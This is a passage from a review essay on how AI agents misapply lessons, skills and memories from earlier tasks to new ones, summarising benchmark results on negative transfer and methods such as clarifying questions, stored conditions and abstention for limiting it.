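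The record took several forms. A full history listed the agent's actions, what it saw and any feedback. A skill kept only general procedures and checks, and a hybrid added some details back. The table shows the share of new tasks solved.

| Earlier experience | ThinkingBox | APEX, files and text | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Full history, before repair | 23% | 42% | 45% |
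| Full history, after repair | 67% | 41% | 45% |
| Skill, before repair | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| Skill, after repair | 64% | 42% | 45% |
| Hybrid, before repair | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| Hybrid, after repair | 60% | 45% | 40% |

In ThinkingBox, the agent did worse when it was given the history of a failed attempt. It failed 27 tasks that it had solved with no history, and solved only eight that it had failed with none. Repairing the history raised success well above the level with no history. But nearly half the apparent benefit of the repair came from undoing the harm done by the unrepaired history. The agent solved 46 tasks with the repaired history that it failed with the unrepaired one, and it had already solved 22 of those with no history.

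The benefit in ThinkingBox came largely from a rule, which holds across its tasks, that agents should open a support ticket before acting and close it afterwards. Agents given the unrepaired history broke this rule on 55 of the 100 new tasks, and those given the repaired history broke it on two. In one pair of tasks, the first customer's insurance had ended eight days earlier, within the 30 days allowed for reinstatement, while the second customer's had ended 35 days earlier. An agent with the corrected skill carried over the procedure without copying the earlier decision. It handled the second customer's ticket properly and refused reinstatement.

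Neither APEX setting showed a comparable gain. In the text-only setting, the agent succeeded with the repaired full history on ten tasks it had failed with the unrepaired one, and failed on ten others where it had succeeded, which the averages don't show. But Zhang and Lin ran each condition only once per task, and agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Even with no earlier experience, the agent's results differed between the two APEX settings on 17 of the 100 tasks. In the text-only setting, its results with the repaired history differed from those with no experience on 24 tasks, not many more than those 17.

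The ThinkingBox gains are too large to dismiss this way, but the 100 pairs belong to only 15 families of similar tasks. When Zhang and Lin compared families instead of single tasks and adjusted for all 24 comparisons, no result remained statistically significant. Repaired experience still outperformed unrepaired experience whichever family they left out.

Another experiment compared a short summary of the accepted work with the same summary plus the steps themselves. Adding the steps raised success from 56% to 67% in ThinkingBox, from 40% to 44% in APEX with files, and from 40% to 52% in APEX with text only. In two ThinkingBox cases, the summary already included the instruction to set the ticket's type to "task", but the agent followed it only when it could also see the steps. These results support using recordings to show how to do something, although the evidence for each setting alone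 is weak.

### An approved method used after the request changed

One APEX case shows how a lesson can override a new instruction. The task was to value a company, which involves converting future cash into today's money, and the result depends on when the cash is assumed to arrive. Full-year discounting assumes the end of each year, while mid-year discounting assumes the middle and so discounts the last amount over five and a half years instead of six.

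The skill from the earlier task recorded full-year discounting of the final amount as approved by the user, but in the new task the user explicitly requested mid-year discounting. In the text-only setting, the agent read the original financial model and calculated both versions, but chose the full-year one, which discounted the final amount over six years. It reported 40.45 and 44.83 instead of the correct 41.62 and 46.22.

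The agent could do what the request asked, because it had already produced the right figures. It was also right to produce a valuation, so in the task as a whole, the error is one of content. The same error is one of scope when considering the rule, because the agent used full-year discounting outside the situation the user had approved it for.

Chance does not easily explain this case. Across the two APEX settings, the agent passed the task in all eight runs with no experience or unrepaired experience, and failed in all six with a repaired history, skill or hybrid. However, Zhang and Lin picked the case after seeing the results, and among 100 pairs some will show a striking pattern by chance. They also did not test the same skill without the word "approved", so the case cannot show whether that label made the agent trust the old method more than the new request.

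A correction can also narrow a rule in the right way. Another request was to analyse a specific file of 2,500 products. With the unrepaired hybrid, the agent merged three files containing 4,900 products and calculated a market share of 22.06%. With the repaired version, it used the specified file and got the correct share, 21.64%.

Sometimes the intended scope of a lesson is unclear. In a task about a stake in 3M, the agent lost most of its marks when given the repaired history, because it used a corrected workbook while the answer key relied on the original. The request did not say which workbook to use. A user who had just accepted the corrected one might well have wanted it again, so Zhang and Lin do not count the low score as proof that the lesson did harm.

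### Rules that lost their conditions

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents leave out when they write down a rule. Their benchmark has 24 groups of business tasks, each group with its own hidden rules. An agent works through five training tasks in a group and writes a skill, which a new agent uses on five different tasks. The benchmark spreads the rules across the training tasks, so the evidence for any one rule may come from a single task.

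The skills usually helped. The four agents that Zhou and colleagues tested gained between 5.2 and 16.4 percentage points on average when they could study the correct answers to the training tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 improved in 23 of the 24 groups. The two cases below are exceptions that the researchers chose to examine.

In the first experiment, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview had to update court records after hearings and work out fees, payment schedules and deadlines. With a skill produced from the training tasks, it scored 73.88% on those tasks. On new tasks, it scored 39.83% with the skill and 48.36% without it. Someone who tested the skill only on the training tasks would have concluded that it worked well.

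The skill had turned observations about particular cases into general policies:

| What the training tasks showed | What the skill made of it |
|---|---|
| One source was reliable for a person's identity | Trust that source for every fact |
| Several answers did not include certain fees | Never charge those fees |
| Some dates were roughly 30 days apart | Use 30 days as the default deadline |
| Some records contradicted each other | Reporting more contradictions is safer |

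Each policy can be right for the training cases but wrong when the jurisdiction, the date of the fee schedule or the status of the case changes. The skill dropped these conditions. The rule about fees also treats the absence of fees in a few cases as strong evidence, although those cases might not have called for them.

One of the new tasks included a case that the court had continued, that is, postponed without a final order. The right response was to leave the case open and charge nothing yet. Treating it as finished would make the outcome, the charges, the entry in the court's system and the accompanying form all wrong. The skill also encouraged the agent to report nine contradictions in the records when there were seven. The agent scored 17.78% on this task with the skill and 40.00% without it. Of the examples in these studies, this one is most like the credit note, because the agent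 had to recognise that a familiar step should not happen yet.

The second case involved patients with low potassium. In a training task, the patient had a level of 3.2 and no symptoms of an irregular heartbeat, so the medical protocol called for potassium by mouth and a follow-up at 08:00. In a new task, the patient had a level of 2.8 and did have such symptoms. For this patient, the protocol called for urgent action, including an electrocardiogram and a follow-up at 18:00, but the lesson from the first patient was to follow up at 08:00.

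The agent, running GLM-5.2, copied the follow-up time literally because the skill had stored it without the condition that made it correct. The agent could read the full protocol during the new task, so the skill had little to add. Across all the clinical tasks in the group, the agent scored 58.92% with the skill and 64.25% without it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent on customer management, purchasing or finance and tested the resulting skills on the other two fields. Skills written from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six combinations, by up to 5.0 points. When the agent learned from scores on its own attempts instead, three of the six combinations improved and the worst loss was 1.0 point. Agents may therefore learn more general lessons from trial and error than from finished answers, which are what a demonstration provides. This result is tentative because it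 rests on only six combinations.

### Old commands in a changed environment

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop in performance in these studies. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation where an agent does household tasks by typing commands. An agent running the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved 72.4% of 134 tasks. When it was given ten records of successful earlier tasks, retrieved for their similarity to the new one, it solved 20.1%.

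The records came from an older setup that used different forms for some commands. Li and colleagues rewrote only 19 of the 877 lines to match the current commands. The number of tasks the agent solved had fallen from 97 to 27, and after the rewrite it rose to 110, a success rate of 82.1%.

The outdated lines lowered the agent's success much more than the length of the records did, although they made up only about 2% of the text. Cutting the records from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 without changing the commands raised success only to 23.1%.

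This suggests that the agent failed more by copying outdated commands than by misjudging where the records applied. The records described relevant household tasks, and they helped once their commands were updated. If the agent's main mistake had been to use a procedure for the wrong kind of task, rewriting the commands would not have fixed it. Similarly, a bookkeeper's agent might keep looking for a "Pay" button after the bank has renamed it.

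The study still shows that examples can strongly outweigh better information. The prompt contained one worked example by a person in every condition, even the one with no retrieved records. The agent did well with that example alone but far worse when ten outdated records were added. Larger and newer models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%.

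Li and colleagues turned the repair into a method called MATE. It removes old instructions from each record, extracts the actions along with what the agent saw before and after them, replaces outdated commands using a fixed list, and shortens the result. With MATE, the smaller Qwen model solved 81.3% of tasks using about a tenth of the text. Without the replacement step, it solved only 51.5%. But someone has to supply the list of old and new commands, and MATE cannot detect when a whole procedure no longer applies.

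*Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar effect after just one earlier task. Its agents had to use tools whose fields or values had changed since they last used them. They succeeded on the new task 46% of the time after one task with the old version, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Each extra task with the old version strengthened the habit by confirming a usage that later stopped working.

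The agents also wrote the old field or value into between 60% and 73% of their memory files and 92% of the notes they saved with a skill.

### When a command keeps its name but changes its meaning

An outdated command that still works but does something else is worse than one that produces an error. Hu and Huang (2026) built an artificial test of this case in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*. Their learner is a program with fixed rules, not a language model, so it is possible to see exactly why it fails.

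In each task, the learner calculates a total from a table of orders. It chooses which records to include, which version of each order to use and what unit the amounts are in. It makes each choice with a command that has a meaningless name, such as D0 or D1. The names are the same in every version of the tool, but their meanings differ. If the first answer is wrong, the learner can try changes on a small part of the data before submitting again.

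Hu and Huang compared a learner that had demonstrations from two earlier versions with one that worked by trial and error alone.

| Test | Trials allowed per task | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions, new combinations of choices | 3 | 100% | 80.33% |
| New version with changed meanings | 3 | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| New version with changed meanings | 6 | 100% | 100% |

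The demonstrations suggested which command to try first. This suggestion was usually right for the familiar versions, but with the new version the learner could waste a trial on a command that now meant something else. More trials removed the harm because the learner had time to work through the alternatives. When the learner adopted the suggested commands without any trials, it succeeded only 24.0% of the time.

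The nine-point difference on the new version is uncertain, since it comes from ten simulated worlds whose results varied widely. Mistakes were also unusually easy to correct in this test, because there were only 18 possible programs and the feedback showed exactly which step was wrong.

After practising on 24 tasks with the new version, Hu and Huang's learner with demonstrations solved every test task at its first attempt. In *Experience Rot*, more experience made agents worse. The results are compatible because these agents' extra experience came from the old conditions, while Hu and Huang's learner practised under the new ones.

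### How similarity spreads a lesson

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that look up stored records of past tasks by their similarity to the new task. They found that the more similar the two tasks were, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect they call experience following.

Three agents tended to reuse a stored answer when a new task resembled an earlier one. One answered questions about medical records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. The driving agent is the closest to learning from one example because it retrieves a single record for each decision. Any competent agent would show some of this pattern, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Reuse becomes harmful when the stored answer is wrong or when a small difference between the tasks matters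 a great deal.

The driving agent did worse when its memory included wrong answers. With a fixed memory of 180 correct records, it succeeded 40.53% of the time. When it also stored all its own attempts, including bad ones, success fell to 32.48%. When it stored only the attempts that came close enough to the correct path, success rose to 50.94%. A bad record could lead to another bad attempt, which then entered the memory and affected later decisions. Xiong and colleagues did not test the agents without any memory, so these figures compare ways of managing memory and do not measure negative transfer.

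Other studies found errors when tasks differed in small but important ways. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to check the statistics in a research paper. Using a similarity measure, it retrieved a successful record about the same paper and code, but the task in that record was to match the paper's description of its data processing to the code. The agent followed the shared context, listed some figures, and never redid the arithmetic that the new task required. It scored 0.333.

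*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) measured how often agents act on such coincidental links. In one example, an agent that has stored several tasks involving heating food learns to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, even when the current task doesn't involve heating. The researchers built tests to trigger these errors and compared agents with and without memory.

On ALFWorld, a memory system called A-Mem raised a Qwen model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. But with A-Mem, the model also relied on misleading patterns more often. Across three kinds of pattern, the rates rose from 7–16% to 33–62%. The misleading cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use.

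### One skill for each completed task

A skill based on one completed task is the closest equivalent to a program learned from one recording. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested such skills with 11 models on office work, data analysis and tasks involving several apps. After each task, the agent wrote one skill and added it to a library. Before each later task, it received up to five skills whose descriptions seemed most relevant.

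Skills that covered a whole task lowered average success from 22.1% to 20.9% when the agent wrote them as text, and to 18.0% when it wrote them as code. A second version of the agent divided each task into parts and wrote a skill for each part. Those skills raised average success from 24.8% to 26.7% as text and to 25.3% as code. The average effects are small, except for the drop when skills for whole tasks were written as code.

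Whole-task skills also made strong models less successful. On the tasks involving several apps, the success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.1% without skills to 58.0% with whole-task text skills and 52.3% with whole-task code skills. Skills for parts of tasks raised it from 68.3% to 72.4% with text and 77.5% with code.

The part-sized skills probably did better because smaller parts fit more tasks, as in Gopalan and colleagues' soil-mixing experiments. Feng and colleagues also gave these skills to the agent that worked on whole tasks, and it did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks. The advantage therefore came from the skills and not just from the way the second agent worked.

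For the bookkeeper, this suggests storing "save an attachment in the monthly folder" separately from "make a payment". An agent could then use the first skill to file a credit note without retrieving the payment steps. It would still have to recognise that the payment skill does not apply.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) examined agents' runs and found misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills and 0.8% of those without. Often the skill contained sensible advice, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition, or kept an assumption that was no longer true. The category includes both misusing a skill and ignoring one, so the figure does not separate over-generalisation from under-generalisation.

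### Comparing the designs

The studies changed different things between the lesson and the new task, and this affects what each result says about over-generalisation.

| Study | Source of each lesson | What had changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lin, discounting case | One repaired task | The requested method | The agent kept a method approved for another request |
| Zhou and colleagues, court case | Five training tasks | Jurisdiction, date or case status | The skill left out the conditions for its rules |
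| Li and colleagues | Ten successful records | The form of some commands | The agent copied old commands |
| *Experience Rot* | One to ten earlier tasks | Fields or values in a tool | The agent kept the old usage |
| Hu and Huang | Demonstrations from two earlier tool versions | What each command did | The learner tried misleading commands first |

Both experiments show that success on an earlier task is a poor guide to whether a lesson will help with the next one. The outdated household records had all come from successful attempts, and the discounting method had passed review. In both cases, the agent could do the new task without the lesson, so the harm did not come from a lack of ability.

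The experiments also show that the same kind of experience can help when the relevant conditions stay the same. Li and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model full records that used current commands, and its success rate rose from 72.4% to 79.9%. UI-Mate's gains came from demonstrations of the same task that the agent then performed, which is an even closer match.

The two studies provide much firmer evidence about outdated details than about misjudged scope. Li and colleagues corrected a few lines, and success recovered across 134 tasks. The discounting and court cases show more directly how a rule can be applied where its conditions don't hold, but researchers selected them from larger sets of results. Neither study tested this explanation by restoring the missing conditions to those skills and running the same tasks again.

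*MemDev-Bench* (2026) offers a way to count such errors instead of relying on a few striking examples. It starts with 76 coding tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory, so a later failure is less likely to be bad luck. The researchers then read the failed attempts of agents using five different memory systems. They attributed a failure to memory only if memory had visibly affected the decision or code change that caused it.

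They found 115 such failures. Most commonly, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the work. In others, it relied on assumptions that did not fit the new task, extended an old solution beyond what the task needed, or kept following it after the evidence contradicted it. A failure could belong to more than one group.

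## Methods for detecting and limiting misuse of a lesson

Developers can add checks at several points to prevent such failures. A system can ask the teacher about a case that the example left open before it chooses a program. An agent can practise the task while it writes a skill, and record where the skill stops applying. Just before acting, it can compare the lesson with the new situation. All of these checks take time or computation, and stricter checks also block more uses that would have succeeded.

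### Asking about a case where the programs disagree

Since the March recording cannot separate "pay everything" from "pay invoices", the agent can look for a document that the two programs would treat differently, such as a credit note, and ask the bookkeeper what to do with it. Researchers call such a case a distinguishing input. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built a synthesiser around this idea:

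1. It finds a program that fits the examples so far.
2. It searches for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two give different outputs.
3. It asks an oracle, meaning any source of correct answers, for the right output and adds the answer to the examples.
4. It repeats this until it can find no such input. The remaining programs then all behave the same, so it can keep any of them.

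Analysts can use the method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. The obscured program can serve as the oracle, so extra questions take little effort to answer, and *Syntia* describes finding the distinguishing inputs as the most demanding step. When the oracle is a bookkeeper, answering the questions becomes the most demanding step.

An ideal yes-or-no question halves the number of candidate programs. About 10^42 programs fitted the first word-splitting example, so narrowing them to one would take log₂(10^42), or about 140 questions, which is more than anyone would answer about one recording.

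More detailed answers reduce the number of questions the agent needs to ask. For example, the agent might ask whether to pay a credit note that arrives in April. If the bookkeeper just says no, both "pay invoices" and "March only" still fit. If the bookkeeper answers "file it in April and pay nothing", only "pay invoices" fits. In the word-splitting task, the second example, a whole line of text, ruled out as many programs as about 73 ideal yes-or-no questions would have.

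A good prior also reduces the number of questions a learner needs to ask. If the learner gives the intended program a probability of 1 in 1,000, it can find that program with about ten ideal questions. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples* (2017), tested a learned ranking on 300 tasks from Microsoft's customers. After one example, the ranking put a correct program first in 69.2% of tasks. Preferring the shortest program did so in only 2.4%, worse than choosing at random (14.2%).

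Gulwani and Jain also suggest grouping a user's data by format and showing the user one item from each group. In a list of postal codes, their software separated "S7K7K9" from codes with the usual spacing. The same approach might show the user a negative invoice because it looks unusual, even if all the candidate programs would handle it the same way. But the approach needs many documents to group, and a single recording does not provide them.

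### Do people prefer questions or programs?

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), Mayer, Soares and colleagues compared two ways of involving the user. Their tool, FlashProg, learns to extract data from a text file after the user highlights a few examples. In one version, users could read the learned program in plain English and replace parts of it with alternatives. In the other, the tool asked questions. It compared the output of its preferred program with the outputs of up to ten close alternatives, found the first place where two outputs differed, and asked the user which text to highlight there, if any. It then added the answer to the examples and learned again.

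The 29 participants extracted data from a list of banks, a page of shopping results and a laboratory log. They made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic tool (p = 0.01) and took no longer. They also made fewer errors when they could inspect programs, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.06). When the question panel was available, 93% used it, while 45% opened the program view. Participants rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 and the program view at 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

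Up to 10^30 programs can fit the examples in a typical session, but in the study the tool never needed more than five rounds of questions for one kind of data. Five questions with three possible answers each can separate at most 3^5, or 243, groups of programs. The tool must therefore have relied heavily on its ranking of programs to find a suitable one. It also helped that many different programs give the same output on a particular file.

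FlashProg asked only about the file the user had opened, so it could not reveal disagreements that appeared only in other files. After answering questions, participants seemed more confident in their results but no more willing to trust the program on other files. An agent that looked for disagreements only in the March folder would never ask about credit notes, but one that searched a year of the supplier's mail probably would.

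More than 50 other people started the study and left before the last task. Those who stayed may have been more patient than ordinary users, who might not answer even five questions.

### Several readings of one instruction

An agent that compares the conditions behind its candidate programs can ask a useful question without finding a new case. *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) describes how Rosie, an agent that learns games and puzzles from instructions, does this. The teacher sets up a position and explains, for example, when a move is allowed. If Rosie knows several meanings for a word, it builds a version of the rule for each and checks which versions fit the position.

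In one puzzle, toads move onto "clear" locations. Rosie had learned from earlier games that "clear" could mean either that a location had nothing on it or that it had no mark. The position allowed one move under one meaning and two under the other, so Rosie asked how many moves there were. The teacher answered "one" and did not have to define "clear".

A second position was more like the March recording because both meanings allowed the same move. Rosie compared the two rules in more detail, found that they differed in the number of clear locations, and asked whether there was one or five. A bookkeeper's agent could similarly notice that "a document from this supplier" and "an invoice" both describe the March attachment, and ask which one matters. If Rosie finds no difference it can ask about, it requests another demonstration.

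Rosie learned all 40 of its games correctly in each of 1,000 random orders, but Kirk and Laird wrote those lessons so that no word had two meanings. They tested ambiguous words in three worked cases, which show that the method can succeed but do not measure how often it fails. The number of versions grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous words, although they report that a sentence rarely contains more than three.

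Questions can distinguish only between interpretations of a lesson that the learner has thought of, so they could not correct many of the runs in Chan and Cotterell's experiments.

### Practising before keeping a skill

An agent can also find some of the answers by experiment. In *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student model practised one task while a stronger model, the educator, watched and commented. Only the student could act and write the skill, and it could test or reject the educator's advice.

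The student received one practice task and a public statement of what might vary in related tasks. For tasks about financial documents, for instance, the variations included how amounts were written and which documents came in a batch. After each of three rounds, a fresh copy of the student's model attempted the practice task with only the written skill. This tested whether the skill worked for a model that did not remember writing it.

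The researchers then tested the finished skills on 155 new cases from 22 groups of tasks in their benchmark, SkillTransferBench. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed. For the expert-written skills, the stronger model practised the task and wrote the skill itself. In the two guided versions, the educator commented either after every ten actions or only when a question was unresolved.

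| Field | No skill | Expert-written skill | Guided, regular reviews | Guided, reviews when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 groups | 72.3 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Systems | 78.6 | 77.9 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| Services | 58.2 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| Data processing | 68.1 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Scientific computing | 66.8 | 72.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Finance | 78.0 | 72.5 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Office work | 90.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

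Expert-written skills produced a small average gain, but they had large effects in both directions. They raised scores on 58 cases and lowered them on 41, while the two guided methods lowered scores on 24 and 21 cases. In finance, the expert-written skills raised the score for checking reports from 73.1 to 100, but lowered the score for sorting financial documents from 92.1 to 60.3. Zhu and colleagues do not establish why. A stronger model may write rules that suit its own way of working, or it may settle too early on rules that fit the practice task.

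In one of the finance lessons, the student narrowed a rule through practice. The educator suggested finding an error in a report by calculating each figure from the others. The student's first version flagged four figures, although only one was wrong. Seeing this, the student replaced the general arithmetic with specific accounting relations, and the new version found the error. In a related analysis, 39 of the educator's 254 opening lessons (15%) were meant to correct problems such as unsupported assumptions, over-generalisation and misplaced confidence.

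The timing of advice also mattered. When the educator commented only after the student had finished a round, the average score was 74.8, about five points below guided practice with regular reviews. A student that receives an objection during practice can test it before building the skill on the assumption in question.

Guided practice used 5.7 to 6.9 million tokens for each skill, compared with about 5 million for an expert-written one. That could be worthwhile for a monthly task but not for one that recurs twice a year. Guided practice raised scores by 2.5 to 8.2 points with two other pairs of models on 10 of the 22 groups. Those results are less certain because the researchers ran each method only once.

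The public statement gave the learners information that a recording lacks. The bookkeeper could similarly write that "the document may be an invoice, a credit note or a reminder, and the amount may be negative". This is easier than demonstrating every case, because the bookkeeper can list what may vary without giving the right action for each case. The experiment cannot show how much the statement helped. But the statement alone was not enough, because the expert also received it and still gained almost nothing on average.

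Every test case also fell within the skill's scope, so the results do not show whether an agent would recognise a task outside it.

### Writing down where a skill stops

A skill's author can state its limits directly. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends listing the cases in which a skill does not apply and the changes that require an agent to recheck its earlier results. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives similar advice based on the failures it reports. On some tasks, agents followed a skill's general recipe instead of a better method they would have used without it, and success rates fell by up to 7.4 percentage points.

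Where a skill's author states its limits matters, because an agent usually chooses skills from their short descriptions. *SkillAxe* (2026) points out that the same word can appear in descriptions of when to use a skill and when not to. For example, a user who wants to "create a new spreadsheet from scratch" should get the spreadsheet skill, but that skill's description may also use the word "spreadsheet" in a warning about chart images without spreadsheets. If the software only measures similarity, adding "do not use for credit notes" to a payment skill's description could therefore make the agent more likely to choose it for a credit note, because the description would resemble the credit note more closely.

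*SkillAxe* addresses this by separately measuring whether a description covers enough of the relevant tasks and whether it excludes neighbouring ones. The phrases for excluded tasks play the same role in a description as C3PO's near-scope prompts do in fine-tuning.

A narrow description can make agents overlook a skill, and they already overlook many. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) offered agents 83 skills while they checked 40 sets of code for security flaws. Depending on the model and software, agents opened a skill in none of the audits, all 40, or some number in between. Only one combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, used skills consistently. For the others, narrower descriptions would mostly have reduced use that was already too low.

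### Stored conditions that the results can correct

If nobody revisits a condition after writing it, a mistake in it can last as long as the skill. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stores conditions that an agent can test and revise. For a new task, the system finds skills with similar descriptions and checks their stored conditions. A language model also judges whether each skill applies, does not apply or is uncertain. The system discards a skill based on this judgement only if the model is more than 80% confident that the skill does not apply.

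On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent solved 71.9% of tasks when it chose skills by similarity alone. Adding the stored conditions raised this to 89.1%, and adding the model's judgement raised it to 95.3%. The judging model rejected 29.6% of the skills that the search found. Some of the rejected skills might have helped, so this figure is not the search's error rate.

Ma and colleagues also compare each skill's rules with what happened. The rules may be too loose if the agent followed them and failed the task, or too strict if it broke them and succeeded. The system drafts a new version, applies it to past attempts, and rejects it if it predicts their outcomes less well than the old version did. Without this test, 9 of 46 revisions made the predictions worse by at least one measure, and the agent solved 75.0% of tasks.

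An agent solved 73.4% of tasks with a fixed set of skills, but 67.2% when it added skills and revised rules only after failed attempts. When it also revised rules that had rejected successful attempts, it solved 95.3%. Training changed the agent's model as well as its skills, so the skills may not account for the whole difference. But the pattern suggests that a system that only tightens its rules will lose useful behaviour.

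This method needs a reliable signal of success. The household simulator reports whether the agent completed the task, but the bookkeeper's agent would not learn that its rule was too loose until somebody found the mistaken payment.

### Comparing a lesson with the new request

A condition can also refer to the reason for a rule. In the discounting case, the agent kept using a method that a user had approved earlier, although the new request named a different one. Zhang and Lin suggest storing each correction with the requirement that justified it and the files it depended on. The agent would then check whether the requirement still holds. UI-Mate can override recorded steps and MATE replaces old commands, but neither feature makes this check, because both adjust how an agent carries out a procedure that somebody has already chosen.

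Zhang and Lin describe an experiment that would test this suggestion, but they have not run it. One group of agents would receive a corrected skill with nothing added. A second would receive the skill with a general reminder to check the new task, and a third would receive the skill with the conditions under which each rule applies. If the reminder worked as well as the conditions, the benefit would come from greater caution rather than from the information in the conditions.

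The experiment would also have to measure the conditions' drawbacks. Zhang and Lin propose counting how often agents still use an outdated method and how often they keep useful habits, such as opening a ticket before acting. They would vary whether the skill describes a rule as approved by the user, since that label might make an agent rely on the rule too much.

### Trying the program on old cases

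A trial run shows what a program would do before users run it for real. FlashProg has a simple version of this. When users consider replacing part of a program, it shows how many highlighted passages the change would add or remove.

The bookkeeper's agent could run its new program on last year's documents without sending any payments. If 5% of the supplier's documents are credit notes, 100 past documents have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The firm's accounts show which documents the bookkeeper paid, so software could list every document that the program would have paid but the bookkeeper did not. Each would be a negative example that nobody had to prepare.

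A trial like this is easy to run when the firm has good records and the agent can simulate the action. It is harder when the task has no written history, or when a step has to be carried out before the agent can see what comes next. Old records may also contain mistakes, so a mismatch between the agent's action and the record is only a reason to review the case.

### Leaving a skill unused

Abstaining means leaving a skill unused when it does not seem to help. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) present SkillApt, which decides when to abstain by comparing runs with and without the skill. They ran 12 tasks both ways for each skill. A comparison scores 1 if only the run with the skill gave the right answer, 0 if only the run without it did, and ½ if both were right or both were wrong.

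For a new task, SkillApt takes the five most similar comparisons for that skill and calculates

p = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the score of a past comparison and wⱼ is its similarity to the new task. The system uses the skill if p is above 0.5. With two comparisons of similarity 0.5, one scoring 1 and the other ½, p is 1.25/2, or 0.625, so the system uses the skill. With no evidence, p is exactly 0.5, so the system abstains.

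Guo and colleagues tested 20 skills on 160 new logic questions and medical calculations, using GPT-5.6 Terra.

| How the system decides | Uses the skill | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses it | 0% | 81.9% |
| The model reads the task and the skill, then decides | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| SkillApt, threshold 0.5 | 26.3% | 91.3% |
| SkillApt, threshold 0.6 | 10.0% | 86.3% |
| Limits written in words from the same comparisons | 33.1% | 85.6% |

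When the model was left to choose when to use the skill, it used it almost every time. SkillApt solved as many tasks while using it about a quarter as often. Raising SkillApt's threshold to 0.6 reduced use further but lowered the success rate by five percentage points.

SkillApt abstained on 10 of the 25 tasks where using the skill gave a better answer or the same result with less computing, which implies a false-alarm rate of 40%. It used the skill on 25 of the 127 tasks where the skill spoiled the answer or only added computing, which implies a miss rate of about 20%. Most of the misses probably wasted computing without doing other damage. In a separate test on 199 tasks, a similar but unsuitable skill usually changed only the amount of computing used, though it turned 12 right answers into wrong ones. Six of the 12 were wrong again when the researchers repeated the tasks.

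The comparisons also show why a log of successes is a poor guide to when a skill should be used. Guo and colleagues ran 240 tasks to collect evidence. The model succeeded on 227 of them with the skill, but it would have succeeded on 204 of those without it. A version of SkillApt that learned only from the successes used the skill on 99.4% of new tasks. Similarly, an agent may pay 50 invoices correctly without learning anything about whether the March recording helped.

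Guo and colleagues' written limits are the closest existing evidence on the experiment that Zhang and Lin propose, and they did worse than the comparisons they were drawn from. But the written conditions in Ma and colleagues' Skill-V seemed to help a lot. The results may differ because Ma and colleagues kept revising their conditions, while Guo and colleagues condensed theirs to about 256 words and did not revise them. The tasks were also very different, so it is still unclear how useful written conditions are.

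The evidence SkillApt uses is hard to collect for a lesson taught once. Each skill needed 24 runs on tasks with known answers, and an agent cannot pay a real supplier twice just to compare the results. Guo and colleagues tested only skills that add text to a prompt, not skills that run scripts or control tools.

### When to ask for confirmation

An agent that is unsure can ask a question instead of acting or abstaining. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) proposes a design in which a procedure stays available if its conditions are met or unknown, but the agent asks about missing information before it acts. If a check rejects an action, the agent may pass the case to a person. Some constraints apply whichever procedure the agent has picked. For the bookkeeper, these could include a ban on paying any document with code 381.

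Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

This assumes that the person would catch the error. If a wrong payment costs 1,656.25 euros and a glance from the bookkeeper costs 1 euro, asking is worthwhile whenever p, the chance of error, is above about 0.06%. Filing a document in the wrong folder might cost 2 euros to fix, so the agent should ask only if it is more likely wrong than right. An agent could therefore confirm every payment and hardly ever ask about filing. But the rule depends on estimating p, and an overconfident model, like those that Chan and Cotterell tested, would underestimate it and ask too rarely.

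Asking for confirmation also makes false alarms less disruptive. Suppose a check on the bookkeeper's agent had the same error rates as SkillApt, which nobody has shown, and the supplier sent 95 invoices and 5 credit notes. The check would stop 38 invoices and 4 credit notes, and let 1 credit note through. If the agent abstained each time the check stopped it, 38 bills would stay unpaid. If it asked instead, the bookkeeper would answer 42 questions rather than approve 100 payments, but one payment would still be made by mistake.

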